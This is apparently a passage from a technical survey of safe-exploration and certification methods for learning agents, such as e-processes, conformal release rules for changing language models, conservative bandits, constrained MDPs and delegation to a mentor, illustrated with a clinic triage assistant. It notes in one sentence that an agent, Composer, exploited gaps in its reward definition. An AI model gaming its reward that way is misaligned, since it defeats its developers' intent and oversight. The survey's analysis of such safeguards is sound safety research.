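If fresh episodes put patients at risk, the clinic could train a model of its patients and run the test on simulated ones. It could easily run 45 million episodes this way, but the Clopper-Pearson bound would then apply only to the failure rate among simulated patients. If the model never generates the kind of patient the assistant mishandles, the test will miss those failures however many episodes it runs.

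In *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, Ma and Zhao (2026) study searches that use a learned model to predict expensive measurements. They prove that if all certified conclusions rest on real measurements, the conclusions are correct with probability at least 1 − δ, however bad the model is. A bad model only wastes measurements. But if predictions count as measurements, there is a procedure that, on a task with two candidates, certifies the worse one with probability 1. It makes no real measurements and relies entirely on the model's predictions agreeing with each other.

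High average accuracy does not prevent this, because the candidate with the highest prediction tends to be overrated, like the actions with the highest averages in the clinic's records. If prediction errors have a mean of zero and a spread of σ, the expected overestimate for the top-ranked of N candidates can be as large as 2σ√(ln N). With σ = 0.1 and 1,000 candidate policies, that limit is 0.53. Ma and Zhao construct a case with Gaussian errors in which the overestimate is at least about 0.2.

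A learned model can contribute to a certificate if the clinic has bounded the model's error with real data. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) accepts a policy change only if its predicted gain exceeds such a bound. The paper shows that an arbitrarily small error in the predicted transitions can reverse the ranking of two nearly equal actions, so the size of the error matters only relative to the gain.

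Their formulas show how much data the original ten-state clinic would need if it knew the rewards. If the model's transition probabilities are off by at most 1 percentage point for any set of next states, the error in the predicted gain is at most 0.2. Certifying that accuracy at 95% confidence takes about 75,000 real trials of each of the 40 state-action pairs, or 3 million decisions, which would require at least 600,000 patients. Testing a single frozen policy directly to within 0.1 takes about 4,600 patients.

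With the model, one set of trials covers any number of later comparisons. By this rough count, the model becomes worthwhile after about 130 policies, provided the patients do not change. Ma and Zhao also warn that evidence for a model's reliability is no longer valid once someone retrains the model or the conditions drift.

The model can still choose which candidates to test. In one of Ma and Zhao's experiments, screening candidates with an audited model cut real evaluations per certified design by a factor of 25. GS and colleagues run their own test episodes in a simulator and add noise to the observations and actions. These tests can expose weaknesses before release, but the resulting certificate covers the simulator with that noise, not the deployment.

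### Evidence that can be checked after every patient

All the tests so far require a frozen version of the assistant. If the assistant updates after every patient, the clinic has to gather evidence across versions. The clinic will also want to check the evidence continuously, but ordinary confidence intervals are not valid under repeated checking. A 95% interval recomputed after every patient will eventually exclude the true value.

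An e-process solves the second problem. Imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets against the hypothesis that the assistant fails at least 5% of the time. Before each patient, the gambler chooses a stake λ. After a success, the money is multiplied by 1 + 0.05λ, and after a failure by 1 − 0.95λ. With λ = 0.5, these factors are 1.025 and 0.525. If the failure rate is exactly 5%, the expected factor is

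0.95 × 1.025 + 0.05 × 0.525 = 1

so the gambler cannot expect to make money. At a higher failure rate, the gambler expects to lose. The running total is an e-process, and a large total is evidence that the failure rate is below 5%.

Ville's inequality limits how often this evidence misleads. If the hypothesis is true, the probability that the total ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. For example, if the gambler stops on reaching 20 units, the expected final amount cannot exceed the initial 1 unit, so the probability of reaching 20 is at most 1/20. The clinic can therefore check the total after every patient and stop whenever it likes without weakening this guarantee. The gambler may also change the stake at any time, as long as they set each stake before knowing the result.

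### Conformal Selective Acting

Khosravi and Huo use e-processes to decide which outputs of a changing language model an operator may release. In their example, a hospital uses a model that keeps learning from the hospital's data, and the contract allows at most 5% of released answers to fail a fixed check, such as a rule about dosages.

In each round, the model produces an answer and a score, with lower scores meaning more confidence. In the experiments, the score comes from sampling several answers to the same question and measuring how often they agree. The method then works as follows:

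1. It starts with a grid of 15 thresholds. A threshold q would release every answer with a score of q or less.
2. Each threshold has its own e-process, which tests the hypothesis that at least 5% of the answers it would release fail the check.
3. A threshold becomes certified when its e-process reaches a limit. Since there are 15 thresholds, each gets only a share of δ, so the limit is higher than 1/δ.
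4. The operator releases an answer if its score is at or below the largest certified threshold, and otherwise withholds it, for example by passing it to a nurse.

The check also runs on withheld answers, because otherwise the method would get no evidence about thresholds more permissive than the one in use. If the result of the check is available before release, the hospital could block every answer that fails. The method is therefore most useful when the result comes later, for example from a laboratory test or a specialist's review.

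The error budget applies only to released answers. If a model produces 100 answers and the hospital releases 50, of which 5 fail, the failures make up 5% of all answers but 10% of the released ones. In one of Khosravi and Huo's comparisons on medical exam questions, an earlier e-process method that controls released errors as a share of all answers kept that share at 12.8%, but 20.6% of the released answers were wrong.

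### The bound and its assumptions

Let N be the number of answers released so far. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the share of released answers that failed stays below

α + ν + c_1 · √( (ln(1/δ) + ln ln(eN + e)) / N ) + a smaller term

at all times at once. Here α is the error budget, ν is an allowance for drift, and c_1 is a constant that the theorem does not specify. Following the steps of the proof with α = 5%, δ = 0.05 and no drift gives a limit of about 26% after 100 released answers, 11% after 1,000 and 5.8% after 100,000. Khosravi and Huo argue that an early cluster of failures already breaches the contract, but the bound is weakest in exactly that period.

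The theorem requires three assumptions. First, the model and the score must be fixed before the result of each round is known, so updates may only happen between rounds. Second, the failure rate must not fall as the threshold becomes more permissive, which means more confident answers must be at least as reliable as less confident ones. Third, a threshold that was safe must stay safe or become unsafe only by a limited amount.

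The limit on drift is the hardest of these to justify. The e-process combines evidence from all versions of the model, so a large total shows only that the threshold was safe in at least some past rounds. In the basic version, a certified threshold stays certified forever. If the model has released 10,000 answers with a failure rate of 2%, and an update then raises the rate to 20%, the overall rate reaches 5% only after another 2,000 released answers, 400 of them wrong.

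A second version cancels all certificates on a fixed schedule and starts again. Khosravi and Huo estimate that each restart takes about 100 to 400 rounds. This version still assumes limited drift between restarts. They also suggest treating a sustained worsening in the scores' calibration as an early warning.

In their live experiment with mathematics problems, the largest safe threshold dropped at three of the seven updates. The estimated drift totaled 0.40. If the whole run counts as one period, their rule for setting the allowance ν would raise the limit from the 40% budget to 80%.

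### How long certification takes

Take a budget of 5%, a true failure rate of 2%, 15 thresholds and δ = 0.05, and consider a threshold that would release every answer. Its share of the error probability is 6δ/(15π²) = 0.002, so the e-process has to reach about 493. Khosravi and Huo prove that the expected time to certification is at most

4 · (ln 493 + 1) / (0.05 − 0.02)² ≈ 32,000 rounds

An operator who knew the true failure rate could choose the best stake, 0.63. Each success would then multiply the total by 1.032 and each failure by 0.4. The logarithm of the total would grow by 0.0121 per round on average, so it would reach ln 493 = 6.2 after about 510 rounds.

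Khosravi and Huo use a stake that depends on the observed failure rate. They divide the estimated margin, here 0.03, by (1 − α)² = 0.90, which gives a stake of only 0.033. The best stake divides the same margin by α(1 − α) = 0.0475. The table compares the approximate waiting times, assuming for their rule that the estimated failure rate has settled near the true one.

| True failure rate | Best possible stake | Khosravi and Huo's rule | Theorem's limit |
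|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 120 | 2,200 | 11,500 |
| 2% | 510 | 6,300 | 32,000 |
| 4% | 5,500 | 57,000 | 288,000 |

Khosravi and Huo call their method rate-optimal because its waiting time grows with the margin and δ in the same way as the lower bound for any test. As with ORLC, the rate omits a large constant. In their simulation with a budget of 30%, the rule took 337 rounds, almost as few as the 317 for the best fixed stake they tried. But at a budget of 5%, its stake is 19 times too small. An operator could use a larger stake and still be protected by Ville's inequality.

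The operator has to withhold every answer until the first threshold is certified. Khosravi and Huo shorten this wait by starting the e-processes on calibration data before deployment. A threshold that would release only half of the answers takes twice as long to certify, because the other half provides no evidence about it.

### Tests on 480 streams and 10,300 live rounds

The largest experiment tests Conformal Selective Acting on eight sets of questions from medicine, law, finance, science and mathematics, with six error budgets and ten runs for each combination. After the first 500 releases, the share of failures among released answers stayed within the budget in all 480 runs. Conformal risk control, a standard method that calibrates its threshold once, also had no violations, but it released nothing in 26 of the 48 combinations, compared with 15 for Conformal Selective Acting.

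These runs are an easier test than a real deployment because the models did not change and each stream consisted of 30 passes in random order over the same few hundred or few thousand answers. The method also released little at strict budgets. At a budget of 5%, the figure in the hospital's contract, it released answers for only one of the eight question sets, a collection of school mathematics problems on which the model already failed only 5% of the time.

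For a harder test, Khosravi and Huo rearranged answers from two of the sets into 16 unfavourable orders, such as easy questions before hard ones. The method again had no violations in 160 runs, but it released nothing for 9 of the 16 orders.

The live experiments come closest to the intended use. Five combinations of model and question set produced 10,300 answers in total, with a small update to the model after every 100. The budgets ranged from 15% to 40%. Khosravi and Huo report no violations in 100 runs and a release rate above 50% in every combination. But each run shuffled the recorded answers and repeated them five times. Shuffling mixes answers from early and late versions of the model, which removes much of the drift the experiment was meant to include.

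The definition of a violation also changed. In the live mathematics experiment, a run counted as a violation only if its share of failures exceeded the budget plus the theorem's slack. That share reached 57.7% in one run with a 40% budget. With the experiment's δ of 0.1, the proof gives a limit of about 48% after 500 releases, without an allowance for drift, so this peak seems to exceed even the looser standard.

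Violations were more common when the method checked fewer answers. In a separate mathematics experiment with a 40% budget, 1 of 20 runs had a violation when the method checked every answer, and 6 of 20 did when it checked one in five or one in ten. The theorem permits failures in up to 20% of runs at δ = 0.1, so 6 of 20 (30%) is above the limit but not clearly inconsistent with it, given the small number of runs.

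### Methods that control only the long-run average

Online conformal methods give up control at every moment and in return need almost no assumptions about drift. The best known is adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021. In a simplified form for the clinic, the release threshold q changes after each patient:

q ← q + γ · (α − e)

where e is 1 if the assistant released an output that failed and 0 otherwise. With α = 5% and γ = 0.01, a failure lowers the threshold by 0.0095, and any other result raises it by 0.0005.

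The guarantee follows from adding up these changes. Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1 and the threshold starts at 1. Once it falls below 0, the assistant releases nothing, so no failures occur and the threshold rises again. It therefore never drops below −0.01. After T patients, this means

number of failures ≤ 0.05 · T + 101

The bound holds for any sequence of patients and any updates to the model. After 100,000 patients, failures make up at most 5.1% of cases. After 1,000 patients, they could make up 15%, and about a hundred could come in a row if the model suddenly broke down. The bound is on failures as a share of all patients, so the rate among released outputs can be higher.

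In Khosravi and Huo's main comparison, adaptive conformal inference exceeded the running budget in all ten runs on each of the eight question sets. That shows how much a guarantee on the running budget differs from the method's long-run bound, but it doesn't contradict that bound.

Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, target the failure rate among released answers. They treat each possible threshold for releasing an answer as an action in a bandit problem, with a loss that penalises both wrong answers and unnecessary abstentions. Their algorithm needs only a user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down on the answers it shows. When it shows an answer, every more permissive threshold would have shown the same one, so a single reaction provides evidence about many thresholds.

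Over T questions, the expected number of wrong answers beyond the budget is of order √T, even if an adversary chooses the questions in response to earlier answers. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this is 100 extra errors for 10,000 questions. These errors add 1 percentage point to the failure rate if the system answers every question, but 10 points if it answers only 1,000. The bound also does not limit how many of them occur on the same day.

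## Limiting losses while the agent explores

Adaptive conformal inference tightens its threshold only after a released output has failed. An operator can instead restrict exploration, so that the agent tries an unfamiliar action only when the worst plausible result would be acceptable. The agent then needs a baseline policy to return to, usually the one the operator already uses.

### A budget for exploration

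Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, describe a company that wants to improve its website with a bandit algorithm but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. If μ_0 is the average reward of the baseline action and μ(a_s) that of the action in round s, their rule is

μ(a_1) + … + μ(a_t) ≥ (1 − α) · μ_0 · t, for every t

where α is the share of the baseline's reward that the company is willing to lose. The left side minus the right side is the budget, which must never fall below zero.

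Suppose the clinic with one kind of patient has always asked a further question, which earns a reward of 0.8 per patient, and α is 0.1. The assistant must then average at least 0.72 per patient. Each baseline patient adds 0.08 to the budget, and each patient with a reward of 0 subtracts 0.72. After 100 baseline patients the budget is 8, which covers 11 patients in a row with no reward. The total reward is then 80 over 111 patients, just above the required 79.92. A twelfth patient with no reward would raise the requirement to 80.64 and break the rule.

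A new action's reward is unknown, so Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, uses worst-case estimates. Whenever UCB proposes an action, the algorithm computes the budget using the lower end of the interval for that action and for every alternative the assistant has already used. If the budget is zero or more, the assistant takes the proposed action. Otherwise, it takes the baseline. An untried action has a lower end of 0, so the assistant has to use the baseline for nine patients before its first experiment.

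Because the algorithm recomputes the whole budget each time, a good action eventually makes up for the shortfall counted against its early trials. Suppose ordering a test earns 0.9 on average, and the intervals are the same as in the earlier bandit with four actions and 10,000 patients. After 55 trials the lower end is 0.54, so the algorithm counts a shortfall of 0.18 per trial, and the total shortfall peaks at 9.9. After about 220 trials the lower end passes 0.72, and the tests as a whole begin to add to the budget. About 124 baseline patients are enough to cover the peak shortfall, and therefore the whole experiment.

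### How much regret the rule adds

A cruder method, which Wu and colleagues call BudgetFirst, uses the baseline until the budget covers UCB's entire regret bound, then runs UCB without further checks. A regret bound of R requires R/(αμ_0) baseline rounds. With the clinic's bound of 2,100 for 10,000 patients, that is about 26,000 baseline patients, more than the clinic will ever see. For a million patients, the method requires about 310,000 baseline patients. If the best action earns 0.9, using the baseline for those patients adds 31,000 to the regret.

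Conservative UCB adds far less. To see why, write the half-width of an interval as c/√n and the gap between the best action and the baseline as Δ_0. UCB proposes an alternative only if its upper end is at least the best action's average, μ_0 + Δ_0, so its lower end is at least μ_0 + Δ_0 − 2c/√n. After n uses, the alternative has lowered the budget by at most about

2c√n − (αμ_0 + Δ_0) · n ≤ c²/(αμ_0 + Δ_0)

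The right side does not depend on n. Each baseline round restores αμ_0 to the budget and costs Δ_0 in regret, so with A − 1 alternatives the extra regret is at most about

(A − 1) · c² · Δ_0 / ( αμ_0 · (αμ_0 + Δ_0) )

For the clinic, this is about 150 over 10,000 patients and only about 200 over a million, because c² grows with the logarithm of T. The expression never exceeds (A − 1)c²/(αμ_0), however good the best action is. Wu and colleagues also prove a lower bound showing that no algorithm can avoid an additive penalty in the worst case.

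The safety constraint still increases regret noticeably in short runs. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) tests this constraint in a setting where the learner offers two items and sees only which one the user prefers. One conservative algorithm had 1.39 times the regret of its unconstrained counterpart, and another had 2.69 times. The second algorithm's unconstrained counterpart was below the required performance level for roughly its first 190 rounds. Always choosing the baseline was safe but gave 3.5 times the regret of the first conservative algorithm and 2.5 times that of the second.

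These guarantees usually assume that the baseline's average reward is known. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016), which extends the rule to settings where users differ, describes this assumption as reasonable for a company that has long used its baseline strategy. The paper also covers the case where the average is unknown.

The budget also accumulates, which is a more serious limitation. After treating 100,000 patients with the baseline, the agent could treat the next 11,111 with no reward and stay within budget. Over a million patients, α = 0.1 lets total reward fall 80,000 below the baseline's. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) limits the expected shortfall to an amount that grows only with the logarithm of T. Its analysis relies on the baseline occasionally trying every action, which a fixed clinical protocol would not do.

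### Baselines for whole episodes

In a task with several steps, an action can look harmless and still lead to a state from which even the baseline does badly. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) adapts the rule to such tasks. If the environment resets after each episode, the rule uses expected returns in place of rewards. After k episodes, the expected returns of the policies used must add up to at least (1 − α)k times the baseline's expected return. As with regret, bad luck in the rewards actually collected does not count against the agent.

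The agent can check the rule in advance using the lower end of a return certificate, so loose certificates slow down learning. Suppose the clinic's baseline has a return of 3.5. With α = 0.1, each baseline patient adds 0.35 to the budget, and each patient whose certificate has a lower end of 0 subtracts 3.15. The assistant can therefore explore with only one patient in ten until its certificates improve. With the version of ORLC whose certificates ran from 0 to 5 for the first 750,000 patients, this phase would last for millions of patients if baseline episodes revealed little about the other actions.

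*Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) imposes a stricter rule, under which the expected reward must stay close to the baseline's in every episode, so a budget saved up in earlier episodes no longer helps. In the one-state clinic, the assistant could still explore by choosing at random. If it tries an unknown action with probability 0.1 and otherwise uses the baseline, its expected reward is at least 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for every patient. This limits the risk each patient faces before the action is chosen, but the one in ten who gets the new action could still receive nothing.

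### Costs that reward cannot offset

All these rules let a high reward make up for harm elsewhere. A constrained Markov decision process records harm as a separate cost and sets a limit d on the expected cost per episode. In the clinic, the cost for each patient might be 1 if the assistant wrongly gives an urgent case low priority and 0 otherwise, with a limit of 0.10. The agent looks for the policy with the highest return among those within the limit. A developer still has to define the cost, and an agent could find gaps in that definition as Composer did in its reward.

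Researchers measure violations in two ways. If C_k is the expected cost of the policy in episode k, the soft violation is the positive part of the sum

(C_1 − d) + (C_2 − d) + … + (C_K − d)

and the hard violation adds up only the terms above zero. Suppose the assistant alternates between a policy with a cost of 0.20 and one with a cost of 0. The soft violation is zero, because each cautious episode cancels a dangerous one. The hard violation reaches 50,000 after a million patients. As *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) points out, a low hard violation implies a low soft violation, but the reverse is false. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) calls the effect "error cancellations".

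Common algorithms tend to alternate in this way. They maximise the return minus a weight times the cost, raising the weight after violations and lowering it when the cost is below its limit. Suppose policy A has a return of 4 and a cost of 0.20, and policy B has a return of 3 and no cost. The agent prefers A when the weight is below 5 and B when it is above 5, so it switches between them as the weight moves around 5.

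In *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023), Müller, Ramponi and colleagues do not consider it safe in practice to let episodes below the limit cancel out violations in others. Their Lagrangian algorithm has regret and hard violation, which counts only the excess above the limit, of order √K over K episodes. With a million patients and one episode per patient, the total violation is 1,000, ignoring constants, so at most 10,000 patients can be treated under a policy that exceeds the limit by 0.1 or more. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) likewise notes that a bound without cancellation keeps violations low in most episodes.

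Some harder problems still have only the weaker kind of bound. In *Primal-Dual Policy Optimization for Linear CMDPs with Adversarial Losses*, Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) allow very large state spaces and an adversary who changes the agent's losses in every episode. They prove bounds of order K^(3/4) on both regret and soft violation, or about 32,000 for a million patients.

Even the hard violation depends on what one averages over. If the assistant tosses a fair coin before each patient and runs A on heads and B on tails, the expected cost is 0.10 for every patient and the hard violation is zero. The assistant still uses A on about half the patients, as it did when it alternated. Keeping the hard violation low does rule out long stretches of violation followed by long stretches of caution.

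### Why the first episode needs a known safe policy

A bound of order √K permits violations, probably most of them early in the run. An operator who wants no violations has to give the agent a safe policy. Suppose one of two actions always has a cost of 1 and the other a cost of 0, and the agent doesn't know which is which. If it picks the first action with probability p, its expected cost is p in one of the two environments and 1 − p in the other. At least one of these is 0.5 or more, so no algorithm can guarantee an expected cost below 0.10 in the first episode in both environments.

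The safe policy's expected cost also has to be some way below the limit. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) randomises between a safe baseline and the policy being explored, which keeps the expected cost within the limit from the first episode. If the clinic's usual protocol has a cost of 0.04 and an unknown policy could cost up to 1, the assistant can explore with a probability of (0.10 − 0.04)/(1 − 0.04), or one patient in 16. If the protocol has a cost of 0.09, this falls to one in 91. A thin margin can weaken the guarantee even when some violations are acceptable. The regret bound in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) has the margin in its denominator, so halving the margin doubles the bound.

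A limit on the total cost of an episode lets a cautious step offset a dangerous one. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) therefore limits the expected cost at each step. It assumes that a safe policy exists, but not that the agent knows it. The agent therefore violates the limits while it explores, and the theorem bounds the total amount by which it exceeds them.

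| Limit on | What it still permits | Needs a known safe policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Total violation, with cancellation | Alternating between danger and caution forever | No |
| Total violation, without cancellation | A limited total, mostly while the agent learns | No |
| Expected cost in every episode | Bad outcomes for a share of patients | Yes |
| Probability of a violation at each step | A violation in a small share of steps | Yes, or an action that is safe by construction |

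### SOOPER and a real race car

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, an algorithm that starts from a cautious policy trained in a simulator or on old data. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the proposed action and then following the cautious policy. If the sum is below the limit, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the cautious policy takes over.

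Suppose a car is allowed at most 5 penalty points per episode and has 2 so far. Under the worst plausible model, a sharp turn followed by cautious driving would add at most 2.5, for a total of 4.5, so the car makes the turn. If the estimate were 3.2, the total would be 5.2, and the car would switch to the cautious policy instead. The car can therefore always finish the episode within the limit, as long as the estimates are right.

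The agent plans its next policy in a learned model of the environment. Simulated episodes end wherever the cautious policy would take over, and the agent then receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would still earn. It therefore learns to avoid a takeover when it can safely do better. The agent also gets a bonus for exploring uncertain situations, so it collects data that will later help prove more policies safe.

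With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. The regret over N episodes is of order Γ^(7/2) · √N, where Γ measures how much the agent can still learn about the dynamics and grows with N. The average regret is guaranteed to shrink only if Γ grows more slowly than N^(1/7). This is true for very smooth dynamics but may not be for rougher ones. The theorem also requires known limits on how abruptly the dynamics can change between nearby states, a model whose error bars are correct everywhere, and a starting policy that is safe under every initially plausible model. In practice, Wendl and colleagues estimate the error bars from the disagreement among several neural networks, and these estimates are not guaranteed to be correct.

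SOOPER was tested on five simulated tasks in which the cautious policy came from an environment with different dynamics. It respected the limits in all five and performed at least as well as every competitor that also respected them. SOOPER then learned to steer a remote-controlled race car, 60 times a second, towards a goal behind three tyres. After training, the car earned about twice the reward of the starting policy, and the measured cost stayed within the limit. The experiment was repeated five times. Even if no run violated the limit, the failure rate could be as high as 45% per run, at 95% confidence. The limit applies to the expected cost, so the car could still hit a tyre in a particular episode.

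### Limits that hold at every step

Linear-quadratic control is a standard model for keeping a machine near a target. The next state is a linear function of the current state and the control input, plus random noise, and the penalty grows with the square of the distance from the target and of the size of the input. In *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control of the Constrained Linear Quadratic*, Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh (2026) study a controller that has to learn this function while respecting limits at every time step, in one run without resets.

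One algorithm first computes an optimistic controller, then blends it with a known safe controller, using as much of the optimistic one as a pessimistic check allows. The blend changes slowly because the limits apply at every step and the machine takes time to settle into new behaviour. Regret over T steps is of order √T, compared with T^(2/3) in earlier work on systems with several dimensions. Over a million steps, ignoring constants, that is 1,000 instead of 10,000.

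The two results give different safety guarantees. The earlier work assumed that the noise stays within known bounds and guaranteed that the limits hold for every possible sequence of noise. Hutchinson and colleagues allow Gaussian noise, which has no upper bound, and guarantee that each limit holds with probability at least 1 − δ at each step. At δ = 0.05, a million steps could include 50,000 violations. They also assume that the known controller keeps the system stable and satisfies the limits with some margin.

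Limits on the probability of harm differ from limits on its average when an action also affects the spread of outcomes. Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, study doses of a drug whose toxicity becomes both higher and more variable as the dose rises. Suppose a full dose has an expected toxicity of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the limit is 0.6. A rule based on the average permits the full dose, although about 31% of patients would exceed the limit if the variation is Gaussian. Their rule adds a margin for the variation:

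dose effect × ( 0.5 + 0.2 · √(2 ln(1/δ)) ) ≤ 0.6

At δ = 0.05, this permits about 61% of the full effect. The algorithm has regret of order d√T, where d is the number of facts about each patient. The operator does not need to supply a safe policy, because a dose of zero has no toxicity in the model. However, a dose of zero may harm a patient who needs treatment in ways that the model leaves out.

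### Learning from human judgements

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people may see answers from many intermediate versions of a language model. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) requires every one of these versions to meet limits on harmfulness. This includes the slightly altered versions that the method runs to find which change would improve the model.

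Training starts from a model known to meet each limit with some margin. The method estimates the current margins from yes-or-no judgements and uses the lower end of each estimate. A penalty that grows as a margin approaches zero steers the updates away from the limit, and no update may use up more than half of any margin. With high probability, every version of the model then stays within the limits on average over prompts and answers, though a version could still be harmful on a few prompts.

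A model with d trainable parameters requires on the order of 1/ε⁸ + d⁵/ε⁷ human judgements to reach a final gap of about ε. With eight parameters and ε = 0.1, that is about 3 × 10¹¹ judgements, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Chen and colleagues trained just eight parameters, in a small adapter on a frozen model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Two other models supplied the scores for simulated evaluators, which gave roughly 157 million judgements per run. In three runs, no version had an estimated margin below zero, and helpfulness rose from 2.39 to 2.74. A price-based method reached 2.94, but 43.5% of its versions broke the limit. Safety during training therefore reduced the possible improvement in helpfulness by more than a third. The experiment does not show that the method would work with real evaluators or with the millions of parameters that developers usually train.

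### When the baseline has to take over

An operator can often supply a baseline, such as a frozen version of the agent that has passed a test on 1,000 patients. Methods that use a baseline to limit losses return to it most often when the agent is least certain. If the environment has changed since the test, the baseline may no longer be safe.

The baseline must also work from whatever state it takes over in. A nurse's protocol may be safe for patients it handles from the start but still fail a patient whose heart attack the assistant has already marked as low priority. SOOPER checks for this by estimating the cautious policy's cost from the states the agent might reach, but its model has to predict the danger before the agent has experienced it. For tasks without resets, Garcelon and colleagues assume that every policy eventually reaches every state, an assumption that excludes errors the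 agent cannot undo.

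## Irreversible mistakes and asking for help

Suppose the triage assistant also maintains the clinic's patient records, and one of its commands permanently deletes them. Every later patient then gets worse care, whatever the assistant does. A state like this, from which the agent can never again get high reward, is a trap. The reward lost by entering a trap grows with the number of patients still to come, so the agent cannot make up for it by performing well later.

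*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls the basic difficulty the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent has two actions it has never tried. One leads to Heaven, where the reward is 1 in every later round, and the other leads to Hell, where it is always 0. If the agent picks one of them with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p, its expected loss over T rounds is about (1 − p)·T if the first of these leads to Heaven and p·T if it leads to Hell. Whatever p is, one of these losses is at least T/2. Learning cannot help, because the agent gets its first useful observation only after it has made the choice.

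### How ordinary regret bounds avoid the problem

Optimistic algorithms such as UCBVI give untried actions the highest possible value, so an agent using one would soon try a command that deletes records. The regret bounds for these algorithms hold only under an assumption that the damage from such a mistake is limited.

Many bounds assume that the environment resets. If each patient is a separate episode of five decisions, for example, a mistake can lose at most five decisions' worth of reward. Other bounds assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, so the most it can lose from a mistake is the reward it misses on the way back.

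Another way to measure regret is to compare the agent with the best policy from its current state. Every action in Hell earns 0, so an agent there has no further regret. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) points out that algorithms designed for low regret in this sense, across sufficiently general environments, eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore at random. An agent that issues the deleting command with probability 0.001 in each round has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of avoiding it for 10,000 rounds.

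### Agents that have to try everything

Asymptotic optimality, a standard that Lattimore and Hutter proposed in 2011, also compares the agent with the best policy from its current state. Let V^π(h) be the discounted future reward that policy π can expect after a history h, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let V*(h) be the highest value any policy could achieve after the same history. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment and with probability 1,

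V*(h) − V^π(h) → 0

as the history grows. The weak version requires this only of the average difference. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents an agent, Inq, that meets the strong standard if its planning horizon is bounded. Inq explores more often the more it expects to learn.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that asymptotic optimality is a dangerous standard. Suppose an agent has tried a command three times with poor results and never tries it again. There is a computable environment that behaves identically until the command is tried a fourth time, then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent sees the same data in both environments, so it never makes the fourth try in the new one either. Its value there stays below the optimum forever, so it is not asymptotically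 optimal.

An asymptotically optimal agent must try every finite plan infinitely often in any situation that keeps recurring. The proof assumes only that the agent cannot get near-maximal reward forever in its real environment. If some plan destroys the agent with probability 1% at each attempt, the chance of surviving n attempts is 0.99ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. So with probability 1, the agent either destroys itself or ends up in a situation where it no longer has any real chance of doing so. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent with real power would normally retain the ability to destroy itself.

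The theorem gives no timescale, and it applies only to agents that must succeed in every computable environment. A Bayesian agent, which weighs environments by their probability, may decide that exploring is no longer worthwhile. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, a familiar action earns 0.5 per round. Another action earns 0 until some unknown round and 1 from then on, but the agent starts with a 50% probability that this change never happens. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start has an expected value of 0.59, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If a try in round 100 fails, the probability that the action will ever earn 1 drops to 1 in 103. Another try then has an expected value of at most 0.46, so the agent stops exploring.

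This agent may miss a large reward, but it has a sensible reason to stop. The result is an argument against asymptotic optimality as a goal, but it does not rule out more modest goals. Cohen and colleagues propose matching the performance of a mentor, a person or trusted policy that the agent can ask to choose an action. Their agent, Mentee, never explores by itself. It hands control to the mentor with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never asks for help.

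### Delegative reinforcement learning

Kosoy's 2019 paper gives a bound for a finite horizon. In each round, the agent either acts or delegates the action to a mentor, whom she calls an advisor. The mentor must meet two conditions in every state:

- The mentor never takes an action that reduces the reward achievable in the long run.
- The mentor takes an optimal action with a probability above some fixed minimum, such as 10%.

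The agent starts with a finite list of N hypotheses. Each one describes how the environment works and how the mentor behaves in it, and the true description must be on the list. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. At the start of each interval, the agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and plans the best policy for it. Researchers call this method posterior sampling.
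2. Before each action, the agent checks all the hypotheses it has not discarded. If any of them implies that the mentor would never take that action in that state, the agent delegates.
3. After each round, the agent updates its beliefs using the new state and, if it delegated, the mentor's choice. It discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold.

The check before each action keeps the agent out of traps. If the true hypothesis is still on the list, and the mentor might take the action under every remaining hypothesis, then the real mentor might take it. The mentor takes only safe actions, so the action is safe.

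The assistant has one hypothesis in which command A archives the clinic's records and command B deletes them, and another in which the commands are reversed. It delegates to the mentor because each command is ruled out under one of the hypotheses, where the mentor would never use it. One delegation is enough to solve this Heaven or Hell problem. When the mentor chooses A, the assistant rules out the hypothesis in which A deletes the records, and it uses A by itself from then on.

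The agent can also outperform its mentor. If the mentor picks at random among safe actions, an agent that always delegates never improves. Kosoy's agent uses the mentor's choices to learn which actions are safe, then plans for the highest reward among them.

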